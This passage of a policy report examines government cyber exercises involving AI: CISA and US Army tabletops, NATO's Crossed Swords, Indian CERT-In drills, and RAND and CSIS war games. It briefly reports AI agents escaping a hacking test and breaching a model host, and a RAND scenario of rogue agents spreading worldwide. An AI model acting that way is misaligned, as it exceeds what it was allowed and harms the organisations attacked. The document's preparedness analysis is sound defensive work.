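An industry body might write the most practical rules, because its members know which protections work and what they cost. Its rules would also be the easiest to ignore, as the electricity industry's voluntary standards showed. The September accord is similar, but it has no shared certificate that a company could lose.

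## Government exercises with AI companies: CISA in 2024 and the US Army in 2026

Inspections and fines can make successful attacks less likely, but some will still succeed. The victim may then need help from the company that built its AI model, the company that hosts it and the government. These organisations will probably cooperate faster if they have practised together. CISA, the US federal cybersecurity agency, held two tabletop exercises with AI companies in 2024 about attacks on AI systems. The US Army held one with AI companies in April 2026 about an enemy that uses AI to attack.

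### CISA's two exercises

On 13 June 2024, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry, ran what CISA described as the federal government's first exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, working through a simulated attack on a system that used AI. The published list of participants names 13 companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Palantir. Officials came from the FBI, the NSA, the Defense and Justice Departments, and other agencies. Anthropic and Google are not named, but the list also includes unnamed "other leading technology firms".

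CISA published the exercise's three-part scenario, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, a notice for water utilities. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* quotes the exercise's definition of an incident. It covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems that depend on it, or of the information they store. The incident must also be "significant enough to cause disruption to the system's behavior".

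Read literally, this wording leaves out a spy who copies a model's weights without disturbing the model, the kind of theft RAND designed its security levels to prevent. It may also leave out a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet. A visible failure is easier to rehearse than a suspected theft because it gives participants something to respond to. When theft is suspected, the model still works, and executives must decide whether to interrupt a profitable service based on an odd log entry.

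CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* sets out four objectives:

- explore opportunities to share information about incidents that involve AI
- examine how companies respond to an AI incident with several stages
- identify improvements to response plans, information sharing and resilience
- assess what the government, industry and foreign partners need from one another

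These topics are worth discussing, but none was a test that participants could fail. A stricter exercise might have required a model's developer to warn every affected customer within two hours, and timed how long the warnings took.

Later in 2024, Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second exercise. It included operators of critical infrastructure that already used AI, and they tested a draft playbook for real incidents. Their presence made the exercise more realistic because customers and developers see different parts of an attack. A power company might notice that a model it bought has started to forecast demand badly, but it would need the developer to inspect how the model was trained, and the developer may not know what the forecasts control.

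### What the playbook asks companies to share

CISA published the finished *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, after about 150 specialists had taken part in the two exercises. In it, CISA asks AI developers, suppliers and customers to report to it attacks on AI systems and flaws that could allow them, and explains what it may do with the information.

Suppose a hospital finds that its scan-reading model misses tumours whenever a particular mark appears in the corner of the image. It could report the model's version, what the mark looks like and when the errors began. The developer could then look for poisoned training data, and CISA could warn other hospitals using the same model, which would otherwise have to discover the problem themselves.

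Sharing is voluntary, and a company may stay silent because a report could alarm customers or help someone sue. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some legal protection when they share information about threats, but Congress has been slow to renew it for the long term. Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025) noted that the law would expire on 30 September 2025. Congress then extended it for only a few months, according to Akin Gump's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation* (2025), a law firm's summary of the 2026 defence bill. The bill left out a longer renewal, so in December 2025 the law was due to expire at the end of January 2026, leaving lawyers with little certainty when advising companies on whether to report an attack.

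Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, promised regular updates to the playbook. CISA does not appear to have published a revised edition or an account of a company using the playbook in a real incident. Its web page on the exercises still describes the playbook as forthcoming.

The July 2026 breach was a good opportunity for companies to share information through CISA. OpenAI had taken part in CISA's first exercise two years earlier, but OpenAI and Hugging Face did not compare their evidence until about a week after the intrusion ended. If both companies had sent reports to CISA, someone there might have matched them sooner. That would have required OpenAI to report the earlier trouble on its own systems, which its staff had not yet recognised as serious.

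### CISA lost many of the people who ran the programme

A playbook of this kind needs people to carry it out, and CISA has lost many of them. In July 2025 its contract with the technology firm ICF expired, and a person familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive that the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative "went from 100-plus ICF contractors to 10". By then a third of CISA's own workforce had left and a major information-sharing council had shut down, according to Axios' *Top U.S. cyber agency keeps shrinking under Trump 2.0* (2025). Some infrastructure operators had not heard from the agency for months.

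The decline continued into 2026. A CISA employee told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that the agency's capacity to provide technical services had fallen significantly, and an April headline in Federal News Network read *CISA cyber partnerships face 'standstill' amid cuts* (2026). In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that the president's budget would cut as many as 766 more jobs, while CISA's acting director planned to hire more than 300 people for critical roles. A few days later, Trump's executive order on AI gave the agency new duties.

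Staff losses may damage an exercise programme more than most other government work, because exercises help to build relationships between the people who take part. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024), on a large exercise about more conventional attacks, concluded that "established relationships are key to effective coordination". If the official who met OpenAI's security team in Reston has left, a new official can read the playbook but will have to find out whom to call at the company.

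### The Army's exercise in April 2026

On 27 April 2026 the Army brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for a half-day tabletop exercise. They came from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank, helped design and moderate the exercise.

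In the scenario, an enemy used AI to attack Army networks continuously during a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific, changing its methods faster than human defenders could respond. The organisers asked participants to identify existing AI tools that could give defenders a decisive advantage across the Army. Participants also discussed weaknesses that come from running old and new systems together, and policies that might slow the adoption of AI.

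The Army wanted the exercise to speed up its use of AI agents for cyber defence, so the event was closer to a consultation with suppliers than to a rehearsal. As the Army describes it, the executives did not have to defend a network or decide how the country should respond, as players in RAND's simulated cabinet meetings do. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, said the Army was looking for existing AI capabilities and was "not here to develop new requirements from scratch".

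Starting from that question makes it easy to miss cheaper solutions. If an intruder gets in through an old server that nobody has updated, replacing the server may help more than buying an agent to watch it. The Army did include its old systems in the discussion, but its own network staff are probably in a better position than 14 technology executives to recommend replacing a server.

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said he took away 19 items for reflection and improvement, none of which was a specific product. The Army did not list them in its account. It said it would test promising tools within 30 to 90 days and aim to give them to operational units soon afterwards. Counting from the day of the exercise, the 90 days ended on 26 July, but the Army does not appear to have announced which tools it tested or bought.

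The Army's previous AI exercise had a more visible result. In September 2025, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll met about 15 chief executives, and the meeting led to a programme called Project ARIA. The programme aims to supply AI models to units in the field, automate the Army's planning and budgeting, and manage its supply chains with AI. These plans create work for technology companies but do not show whether the Army's capabilities improved.

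### How an attack on AI differs from an attack by AI

CISA and the Army both called their events AI tabletop exercises, but they prepared people for different problems.

| | Attack on an AI system | AI-enabled attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest part at the start | Telling an attack from an ordinary fault in the model | Responding before the attacker changes methods |
| Where the evidence is | Split between the developer, the cloud company and the customer | Mostly on the victim's own network |
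| Most difficult decision | Whether to switch off the model or return to an older version | How much automated defences may do without asking |
| Useful measurement | Time until every affected organisation gets a warning | Number of moves the attacker makes before a block takes effect |

When someone attacks an AI system, the first signs may look like a bad software update. Suppose a bank's model starts approving loans it should reject. An attacker may have poisoned its training data, or interest rates may have changed and the model handles the new conditions badly. The bank needs the developer's help to find out, and the developer may need records that contain customers' private information. If they return to an older version too early, they lose the newer one's improvements and may restore flaws it had fixed, but bad loans accumulate while they wait. A tabletop exercise is a good way to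 practise this because most of the difficulty is in settling what information each side shares and who makes the decisions.

In an attack by AI, the victim's systems may be ordinary, and the main problem is time. If the attacker changes methods every ten minutes and the defenders need 40 minutes to notice a method, discuss it and approve a block, the attacker is starting on the fifth method by the time they have blocked the first. Hiring more people does not help much if each block still needs the same approval. Eubank distinguished human speed, machine speed and "organizational speed", and the last may be the slowest.

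The Army could let software disconnect a suspicious computer without human approval. But an attacker who learned the rule could fake an intrusion and trick the Army into disconnecting its own supply system during a crisis. Commanders therefore need to decide in advance which systems the software may never disconnect and who can overrule it. Commanders can make these decisions in a tabletop exercise, but the exercise cannot show whether the software would react in time, because the simulated attack pauses while people talk.

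A July 2026 incident combined both problems when AI agents attacked a company that hosts AI models. The agents belonged to a company that had taken part in both CISA's and the Army's exercises. By the organisers' descriptions, neither exercise used a scenario in which a participant's own software was the attacker. That scenario is now one of the most realistic available, and it raises questions the others do not, such as whether a company would report its own agents to the government before consulting its lawyers.

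### What NATO tested in a live exercise

*AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026) reports that more than 250 people from over 40 countries took part in Crossed Swords, an annual exercise in Tallinn, from 2 to 6 November 2026. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training institution that supports the alliance, organises the exercise. Most exercises of this type train defenders, but Crossed Swords also trains people to attack. *Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025), written by the directors of the 2025 event, describes it as practice for specialists who carry out cyber operations and for the commanders who direct them. The 2025 exercise, which had about 240 participants, also included experiments with AI.

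In NATO's 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, participants built, deployed and evaluated their own AI agents for cyber operations (Fox and Lion, *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month*, 2026). They used Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, and the organisers emphasised human oversight. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the exercise as offensive training that combined cyber and conventional military operations.

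A live exercise can correct overconfidence that a discussion cannot. In a discussion at the Pentagon, an executive can say that an agent would find an intruder within five minutes, and nobody can prove otherwise. In the live exercise in Tallinn, the agent had to perform the task, and its supervisors would have to notice if it misread its instructions, attacked the wrong machine or got stuck. They would also learn whether they had time to understand the agent's proposals or simply approved them all, as Gekker and colleagues expect people who review many requests to do.

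The results would still not fully apply to an ordinary organisation. Organisers build the network for the exercise, so it is unlikely to contain all the forgotten servers and undocumented connections of a real one. The participants are specialists who expect an attack that week. A hospital would also learn little about stopping an attacker's agent from efforts in Tallinn to help one succeed, unless the organisers shared what the agents found difficult.

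An exercise in which AI agents carry out attacks also needs strong containment. OpenAI's hacking test was supposed to stay inside its own environment too, and a military exercise brings together agents that many people have built in a short time. Australia's guidance on AI testing, published six days after Crossed Swords ended, would suit such an exercise well, especially its advice to rehearse an emergency shutdown.

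### Exercises for banks, power companies and military bases

India has involved far more organisations than either American agency. In June and July 2026, CERT-In ran ten exercises and drills on resilience against attacks that use the most capable AI. According to webindia123's *Govt steps up cyber defence against AI-enabled threats with sector-wide security exercises*, which cites a ministry statement, they drew 1,470 participants from 345 organisations. The participants came from fields such as power, telecommunications, banking, transport, education, health care and space, and would have to respond to an attack, whereas the Army mainly invited people who might supply the tools.

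The average organisation sent about four people. That may be enough to practise the most important decisions if one of them can disconnect a payment system and another knows how to restore it, but if all four work in compliance, their colleagues will still be unprepared.

A few months later, the AI-enabled thefts from Indian banks and financial firms began. This doesn't show that the exercises failed, because the firms that lost money may not have attended, and the exercises may have limited the damage at those that did. CERT-In ran the exercises and has received reports of the attacks, so it could compare how quickly attending and non-attending firms noticed intrusions and stopped suspicious payments. Even a rough comparison would be better evidence than attendance figures. Firms that chose to attend may already have been more careful, as with Cyber Essentials, so CERT-In would need to compare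 them with firms that had similar defences beforehand.

Section 1093 of the 2026 defence act requires the US Defense Department to hold a broader, nationwide tabletop exercise by 18 December 2026, according to Akin Gump. The exercise is meant to test how well military bases and the civilian infrastructure around them would withstand severe weather or an enemy attack. Possible attacks include cyber incidents that hit "intelligent energy control systems", traffic management and emergency services.

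Akin Gump's summary does not mention attackers who use AI, but the exercise could easily include them. A military base may have excellent network security and still depend on the local power company, whose staff might never have spoken to the base commander. An AI-enabled attacker could strike the power company, the traffic lights and the ambulance service at once with fewer people than this used to require. A nationwide exercise can reveal that several organisations plan to borrow the same emergency generators, which none of them would learn from practising alone.

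### Whether taking part helps companies to sell

Governments have good reasons to invite companies to these exercises. Only the developer of a closed model can inspect its weights or switch it off everywhere, and cloud companies run much of the equipment that an attacker would use or target. CISA therefore could not have rehearsed a response to an attack on AI with officials alone. The conflict of interest depends on what the companies do in the exercise.

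In CISA's exercises, the companies mostly acted as themselves, practising how they would respond and whom they would tell. They also got some publicity. CISA's press release on the first exercise carried statements from ten of the 13 companies it named, and several of the ten, including Cranium, HiddenLayer and Protect AI, sell security for AI systems. Protect AI's chief executive called for "securing AI commensurate to the value it delivers", which would benefit the company. The release ends with a disclaimer that CISA does not endorse any company or product. The publicity probably had little influence on the playbook, whose main request is that companies share information rather than buy anything.

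The Army's exercise had a more serious conflict of interest, because the Army asked companies that sell AI for cyber defence which AI it should use. None of Eubank's 19 items named a product, which is somewhat reassuring, but a finding can favour a supplier without naming it. "Defenders need agents that can isolate a computer without human approval" sounds neutral, but only a few companies may sell such agents, and their executives may have been in the room when someone suggested it.

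At Crossed Swords, OpenAI provided the tool that participants learned to use. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, reports that the company also helped NATO operators build and deploy their agents. People who have spent a week with one company's product are likely to find it easier to use than a competitor's, and these participants came from more than 40 countries. The market is also growing quickly. DiMolfetta and Konkel (2026), in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says*, report a large increase in NATO's spending.

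But OpenAI was already pursuing this business. In March it was considering an agreement to put its AI on all of NATO's unclassified networks, according to AInauten's *OpenAI Considering Contract for NATO Unclassified Networks*. Eleven days after Crossed Swords ended, *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, by OpenAI, announced that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens of OpenAI's models a month. The exercise may have strengthened the relationship, but it didn't start it. Zorz (2026) reports in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* that Dylan Browne, who runs NATO's communications agency, said experience with the models would help the agency "evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions". An agency that has mostly used one company's models will know much more about that company's strengths than about its rivals'.

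Nobody has shown that taking part in any of these exercises led to a sale. A list of later contracts would not prove it, because governments invite their largest suppliers, which win many contracts anyway. If ten of the Army's 14 companies won cyber defence contracts in the following year, but nine of them had also won contracts the year before, the exercise probably made little difference. It would be more suspicious if a company that had never sold to the Army suddenly won a contract for a tool that matched one of the 19 items.

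The Army could reduce the problem without excluding anyone. It could publish the needs it identified and let companies that were not invited compete to meet them. In its planned trials, it could run the same simulated attack against two similar units, only one of which has the new tool, and measure how far the attackers got. The Defense Department's NSA-certified teams, which attack its systems with permission, would be better judges of a tool than the executives who sell it. Section 1507 of the 2026 defence act makes it harder to cut these teams.

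### What outsiders can judge when the findings stay closed

Organisers usually publish how many people came and what they discussed. Neither shows whether anyone became better prepared.

| Exercise | Figures made public | What would show an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, 2024 | About 150 specialists over two exercises | Companies warn one another sooner in real incidents |
| US Army, April 2026 | 14 executives, 19 items to consider | The same simulated attack does less damage a year later |
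| CERT-In, June and July 2026 | 1,470 participants, 345 organisations | Firms that took part stop intrusions faster than similar firms |
| Crossed Swords, November 2026 | More than 250 participants, over 40 countries | People catch more of their agents' mistakes in time |

Some secrecy is justified. A public list of weaknesses in Army networks would help the enemy in the scenario, and companies will speak less freely if they expect their mistakes to appear in a public report. But not everything needs to be secret. CISA published at least eight numbered findings from Cyber Storm IX, including the unflattering one that participants thought more could be done to make information-sharing networks useful. It could have done the same for its AI exercises. The playbook contains CISA's advice but doesn't describe what went wrong during the exercises.

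European agencies have also published results that outsiders can check. According to Zorz, the EU's cyber agency and its emergency response team used several companies' AI models to look for flaws in 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 percent of them, or about 84. This does not measure how many flaws the models missed, and Fox and Lion adds that the review covered source code, not live applications. But the maintainers had not sold the models, and readers can see what they counted. NATO's figure of 300 billion tokens measures only how much text went through OpenAI's models, not whether the work was useful.

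The Army could publish similar figures without describing any weaknesses. For example, it could report that it had assigned 15 of the 19 items to a named office with a deadline, finished nine, and tested five of those nine in a second exercise. Congress could review the details in private and check that finishing an item had involved more than writing a new policy document. If all 19 items were still under consideration next year, it would also be useful for the public to know that.

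## War games for policymakers: RAND's simulated cabinet meetings and CSIS's game with Congress

In exercises like CISA's, companies and agencies practise sharing information. Even if they share it perfectly, someone in government still has to decide what to do and have the authority to do it. In war games for policymakers, players rehearse those decisions by taking the parts of senior officials and choosing a response before they have all the facts. These games do not test whether technical defences work.

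Two recent American games dealt with attacks that use AI. In RAND's game, the players did not know who was attacking. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran the other game for members of Congress in July 2026. Its players suspected China but did not know how far China would go.

### An attack nobody can trace

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. Players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. A run takes two hours and players do not need to prepare, so RAND can repeat the game with many different groups. Players assume that technology and world politics are about the same as on the day they play, so they must respond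 with roughly the existing government.

In the first turn, the players learn that a huge cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. The attack targeted driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the computers that control water and power systems. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world but cannot say who is responsible. The players discuss taking military action against states that may be involved and shutting down digital systems to contain the damage.

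The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started to take over factories. Nobody knows their goals, and they do not communicate. The players review their earlier advice and decide what to tell the president next.

RAND ran the game four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

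| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior government leaders | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

The officials came from the intelligence agencies and the Defense, State, Treasury and Commerce Departments, and the former officials included deputy secretaries. In two of the runs, some players had held posts like the ones they were playing. But analysts filled 33 of the 50 seats, and the third run had only one current or former official. Analysts may be as good as officials at noticing that a plan is missing, but their choices are weaker evidence of what a real cabinet would do, because they have never had to answer for a decision that could start a war.

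### Why the players needed to know who did it

In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to act first to stop further Chinese moves, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If an AI agent had acted alone, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agent spread.

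A government cannot easily do all of these at once. If it mobilises against China and then discovers that a rogue agent was responsible, it has antagonised the country whose help it most needs. But if it shares its evidence with China, it may be showing the attacker how much it knows.

The players also worried about further attacks, and said uncertainty about these would push them towards more aggressive responses. This is dangerous because they would feel the most pressure to act in the first few days, when they knew least about who was responsible.

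They did find some measures that, unlike retaliation, didn't depend on knowing who was to blame. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The Hugging Face breach supports this approach, since the company stopped the intrusion by 13 July, a week before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

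RAND's players asked for a faster way to trace AI-enabled attacks and a way to tell accidents from deliberate attacks. Better technology would solve only part of the problem, because naming an attacker publicly is a political challenge as well as a technical one, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Dark Reading's *Cyber war game shows how federal agencies disagree on incident response* describes an older war game in which a participant named Rosenbach complained that the United States habitually delays its response because it demands too much confirmation. Another participant, Spaulding, accepted that acting quickly might be right but wanted the government to consider the effect on private organisations first.

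Officials could settle some of this disagreement before a crisis by deciding how sure they need to be before taking each kind of action. They might agree to isolate a data centre if there is a 30 percent chance that it is spreading the attack, but require near certainty before using military force.

### What the players asked for

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines without shutting down everything else, and doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or which to unplug first. They resorted to the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which was too general to help with either decision. They would also need help from the companies that make and run the machines, many of which are imported.

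Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into robots and vehicles. Two groups discussed how these switches could affect security and civil rights. Their concern is reasonable, because a switch that lets the government stop every driverless car in a city could let a hacker do the same.

In the second turn, all four groups wanted to strike back at the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four also wanted backups for essential systems, such as finance, food and health care, and a back channel to China set up before the crisis. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, has since called for something similar. *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI* (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026) quotes him as saying that China's Communist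 Party doesn't want rogue agents hacking its water authorities "any more than we do".

Only one of the four groups raised the possibility that the agents had compromised the phone and data networks that the response depended on. All four recommended large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments, which would be very difficult without those networks. Repeating a game with different people is valuable because a single run could have missed this problem.

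Two groups discussed what to ask the public to do and could not agree. Some players thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines. Others replied that people would also destroy equipment the country needed for its recovery.

Smith and colleagues suggest three priorities: the ability to analyse AI models and attacks quickly, probably in partnership with AI companies; infrastructure that can survive an attack; and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. These are mostly the players' own requests, and RAND has not shown that any of them would work. Players can easily ask for new capabilities in a game because nobody has to pay for them. RAND plans to give some future players capabilities such as rapid attribution and see how much these help, which would be much better evidence.

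### Members of Congress against an AI opponent

CSIS's game made players choose between defences. Republicans and Democrats from the House committees that deal with homeland security and with competition with China played the US government on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI said its agents were behind the Hugging Face breach. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the opponent was an AI agent, also called Red Kraken, which the designers had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

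The game is set in the summer of 2027, when China holds its largest military exercise yet around Taiwan and effectively cuts the island off. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that the players could not tell whether China meant to intimidate Taiwan, blockade it or invade. They also learned that Chinese hackers seemed to be targeting the ports, railways and airports that American forces would need.

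Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. The five traditional targets were ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five were credential targeting, misinformation, sensor manipulation, logistics optimisation and prompt injection. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

| Move | What the members defended | What Red Kraken attacked |
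|---|---|---|
| 1 | A mixture of traditional infrastructure and AI systems | West Coast ports, which it disrupted for about three to five days |
| 2 | Major transport hubs, leaving important commercial services exposed | Ports again, along with logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers, carriers and the government |
| 3 | A wide range of targets | Undefended AI logistics software, including the data it uses to forecast demand and route cargo |

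By the third move, Red Kraken had switched from stopping cargo to corrupting the information people use to direct it. This may be harder to notice than a closed port because every system could still appear to be working. For example, if someone alters a demand forecast, the software might send a ship full of spare parts to a base that doesn't need them.

CSIS concludes that China could gain a great deal without causing permanent damage. Delays at a few port terminals can spread to trucks, trains and warehouses, and occupy leaders who are still working out whether a war has begun. Red Kraken's goal was to gain time for China, so even a three-day disruption could count as a success.

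These targets are realistic. US officials say that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, has spent years getting into American communications, energy, transport and water systems. Microsoft reported in 2025 that another group, Silk Typhoon, had tried to break into IT suppliers to reach their customers. But the resemblance doesn't confirm the game's prediction, because CSIS trained Red Kraken on past Chinese operations, which made it likely to choose similar targets.

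CSIS draws many recommendations from the game, including that Congress renew the law that protects companies when they share information about threats, extend cybersecurity grants for state and local authorities to 2035, and restore a centre that shared warnings with those authorities. It also wants federal contracts and grants to require tested ways to restore an earlier version of an AI model, and procedures for continuing work by hand if software fails.

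The members left logistics software undefended, so the game supports paying more attention to that software. The game offers much less support for the grants or the information-sharing law, because CSIS did not compare how the members did with and without them. CSIS also stands to benefit from one of its proposals, which is for Congress to fund more games against AI opponents and work with think tanks "like CSIS" to test bills this way.

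### Who commands in a national cyber emergency

In the CSIS game, members defended a port by putting tokens on it, but the real government has much less control. Andrew Faulhaber writes in CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* that private companies own and operate most critical infrastructure. These companies have to cooperate with the government only under some regulations, contracts and emergency powers. The members discussed how closely to work with them, but the token rules assumed that the members' orders would be carried out.

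Authority within the government is also unclear. CISA is the national coordinator during a major cyberattack, but Faulhaber says it lacks clear powers to direct other agencies. The agencies are supposed to work together in the Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which he describes as an informal forum.

Suppose CISA wants power companies to disconnect a type of controller that an attacker has infected. The Energy Department fears this will cause blackouts, and the Pentagon objects because several bases depend on the same power lines. CISA can bring them together, but it cannot make either agree. Someone at the White House will have to decide, perhaps hours later, and then persuade the power companies.

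The military's role has been uncertain for years. The Atlantic Council's *Cyber and Deterrence* (2017) noted that a 2016 Obama administration directive assigned federal roles in cyber incidents without explicitly mentioning the Defense Department. Yet the department's strategy said it would be ready to defend the country against cyberattacks of significant consequence. In the first turn of RAND's game, with 26 people dead and no known attacker, officials could reasonably disagree about whether they were facing a crime, a disaster or a war.

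Harding (2025) explains in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* that the United States has usually treated cyberattacks as natural disasters or crimes. CSIS designed three earlier games to find out whether deaths would lead policymakers to consider stronger responses, including military force. Harding and Dickson concluded that policymakers have "no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict".

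Faulhaber proposes an operations centre that would let CISA, the Energy Department, the FBI, the military, the intelligence agencies and state and local officials work in the same building. This would help if an attack disrupted digital communications, a problem only one of RAND's groups raised. But people in the same building can still disagree, so his other proposal, a lead organisation with more authority, is probably more important.

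Faulhaber suggests CISA for that role. CISA has lost about a third of its workforce, and this would give it power over much larger departments. *The Cyber Gap*, a Council on Foreign Relations report on Chinese hacking by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, also recommends that the government rebuild its capacity. In the meantime, the president could put in writing who makes which decisions during the first day of an attack, and when a dispute must go to the White House.

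New powers over AI companies would solve only part of the problem. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a developer to shut down its model. In the second turn of RAND's game, the agents are already running on other people's machines around the world, so the developer might be unable to obey.

### Sector plans that are more than ten years old

A presidential memorandum also requires CISA and the agencies responsible for each of 16 critical infrastructure sectors to update the sectors' protection plans every two years. They have often failed to do so, and some plans are more than a decade old, according to *Warner Introduces Bill to Update Our Country's Cybersecurity Plans* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office.

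With good plans, RAND's players could have answered some of the questions that stopped them. A plan for the water sector, for example, could specify which control systems to disconnect first, how long a city can manage without them and who has the authority to give the order. A plan written ten years ago is unlikely to cover AI agents that break into many water companies at once.

Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act on 10 June 2026. It would require CISA to:

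- update all 16 plans within nine months, working with other agencies
- assess each sector's exposure to threats such as AI-enhanced attacks, deepfakes and weaknesses in the AI supply chain
- send each plan to Congress within a month of finishing it
- update the plans every two years

The agencies have already missed one two-year deadline, so another may not achieve much by itself. The duty to send the plans to Congress is more promising, because members would find out which ones were late. But CISA would have to finish a plan about every 17 days with its reduced staff, so it might update each old plan only by adding a page about AI.

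Warner's summary of the bill lists no requirement to test the plans. A war game would be a cheap way to test them. Organisers could give players the new water plan, tell them that an attacker has taken over pumps in three cities, and see whether they can find the right person to call within ten minutes. RAND already intends to let players in future games criticise ready-made playbooks.

### What a war game can and cannot show

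War games are a good way to find missing plans and confused authority, and one run can be enough. If experienced officials can't say who could stop a fleet of driverless cars, either no plan exists or the people who need it don't know about it. That is worth fixing even if RAND's scenario never happens, because officials could face the same question in an ordinary criminal attack.

A game cannot show how likely an attack is. Rogue AI agents appeared in all four runs of Robot Insurgency because RAND wrote them into the scenario. Smith and colleagues chose to focus on a loss of control because the damage could be so large, although they consider it unclear how one might happen. The Hugging Face breach has made the scenario easier to imagine, but the agents in that breach broke into a few companies' systems and did not take over the world's factories.

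Agreement between the four groups is also weaker evidence than it seems, because everyone received almost the same briefing. It described a worldwide threat that did not respond to messages, so it is not surprising that every group wanted international cooperation.

The lessons of a game also depend on which crisis it simulates. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2024), another Washington think tank, complained that a growing number of games about Taiwan study an invasion or a blockade, which planners call the "most dangerous" scenarios, while other forms of pressure get little attention. It ran an exercise on the scenario it considered "most likely", in which China relies heavily on economic pressure and hacking. US spy agencies judged in 2026 that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027 and would prefer to take control without force, according to Defense One.

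Another simulation in the autumn of 2026 led to different advice from CSIS's. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* that the organisers want Washington to prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taipei without starting an open war. A government that relied only on Red Kraken would probably spend first on American ports and logistics software, while one that relied only on the autumn simulation might prioritise keeping hospitals and banks running during months of lower-level attacks. The games cannot show which crisis is more likely, so officials have to use intelligence about China's intentions to decide how much to spend on each.

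War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* distinguishes cyber war games designed for research from those designed to teach. For example, the US Naval War College used a game in 2017 to study when an attack on infrastructure becomes a national security incident. The Atlantic Council runs a competition to educate students. CSIS's game was a good way to teach members of Congress that they cannot defend everything. It is weaker as research because CSIS based its conclusions on one group playing three moves.

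### How the rules and the AI opponent shape the result

CSIS found that an adaptive attacker moves towards whatever the defender neglects. This is probably true of real attackers, but the rules of the game made it almost inevitable. Suppose each side has 20 tokens and Red Kraken sees the members' defences before it attacks. If the members put two tokens on each of the ten targets, Red Kraken needs five to win one, so it can win four. If they instead put four on each of the five traditional targets, Red Kraken can win the other five with three tokens each. In this example, Red Kraken can win at least four targets however the members arrange their defences.

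The game could make defence look more hopeless than it is. Each token protects only one target, whereas a software company that fixes a flaw may protect every port that uses its product. A real attacker may also fail to see where the defences are weak.

Unlike a written scenario, an AI agent playing the opponent responds to what the players do. It can also play the same crisis hundreds of times, so organisers could change the amount of warning or the order of the attacks and see whether the same defences still worked.

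But the agent's choices depend on what its designers gave it to learn from. Documented operations are those that somebody noticed, and experts told RAND that most attacks by well-resourced states never become public. Red Kraken may therefore imitate the Chinese operations that went wrong better than those that succeeded. Its material also included CSIS's own studies of cyber strategy. In the executive summary of that series, CSIS argues that the United States has dangerously neglected its defences. If the agent finds neglected defences, it may partly be repeating its designers' opinion.

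An agent also doesn't suffer the consequences of an attack. China's leaders would have to consider whether attacking American ports might start a war they didn't want or lead to their removal from power. Red Kraken could focus on causing delay unless its designers made it account for those risks.

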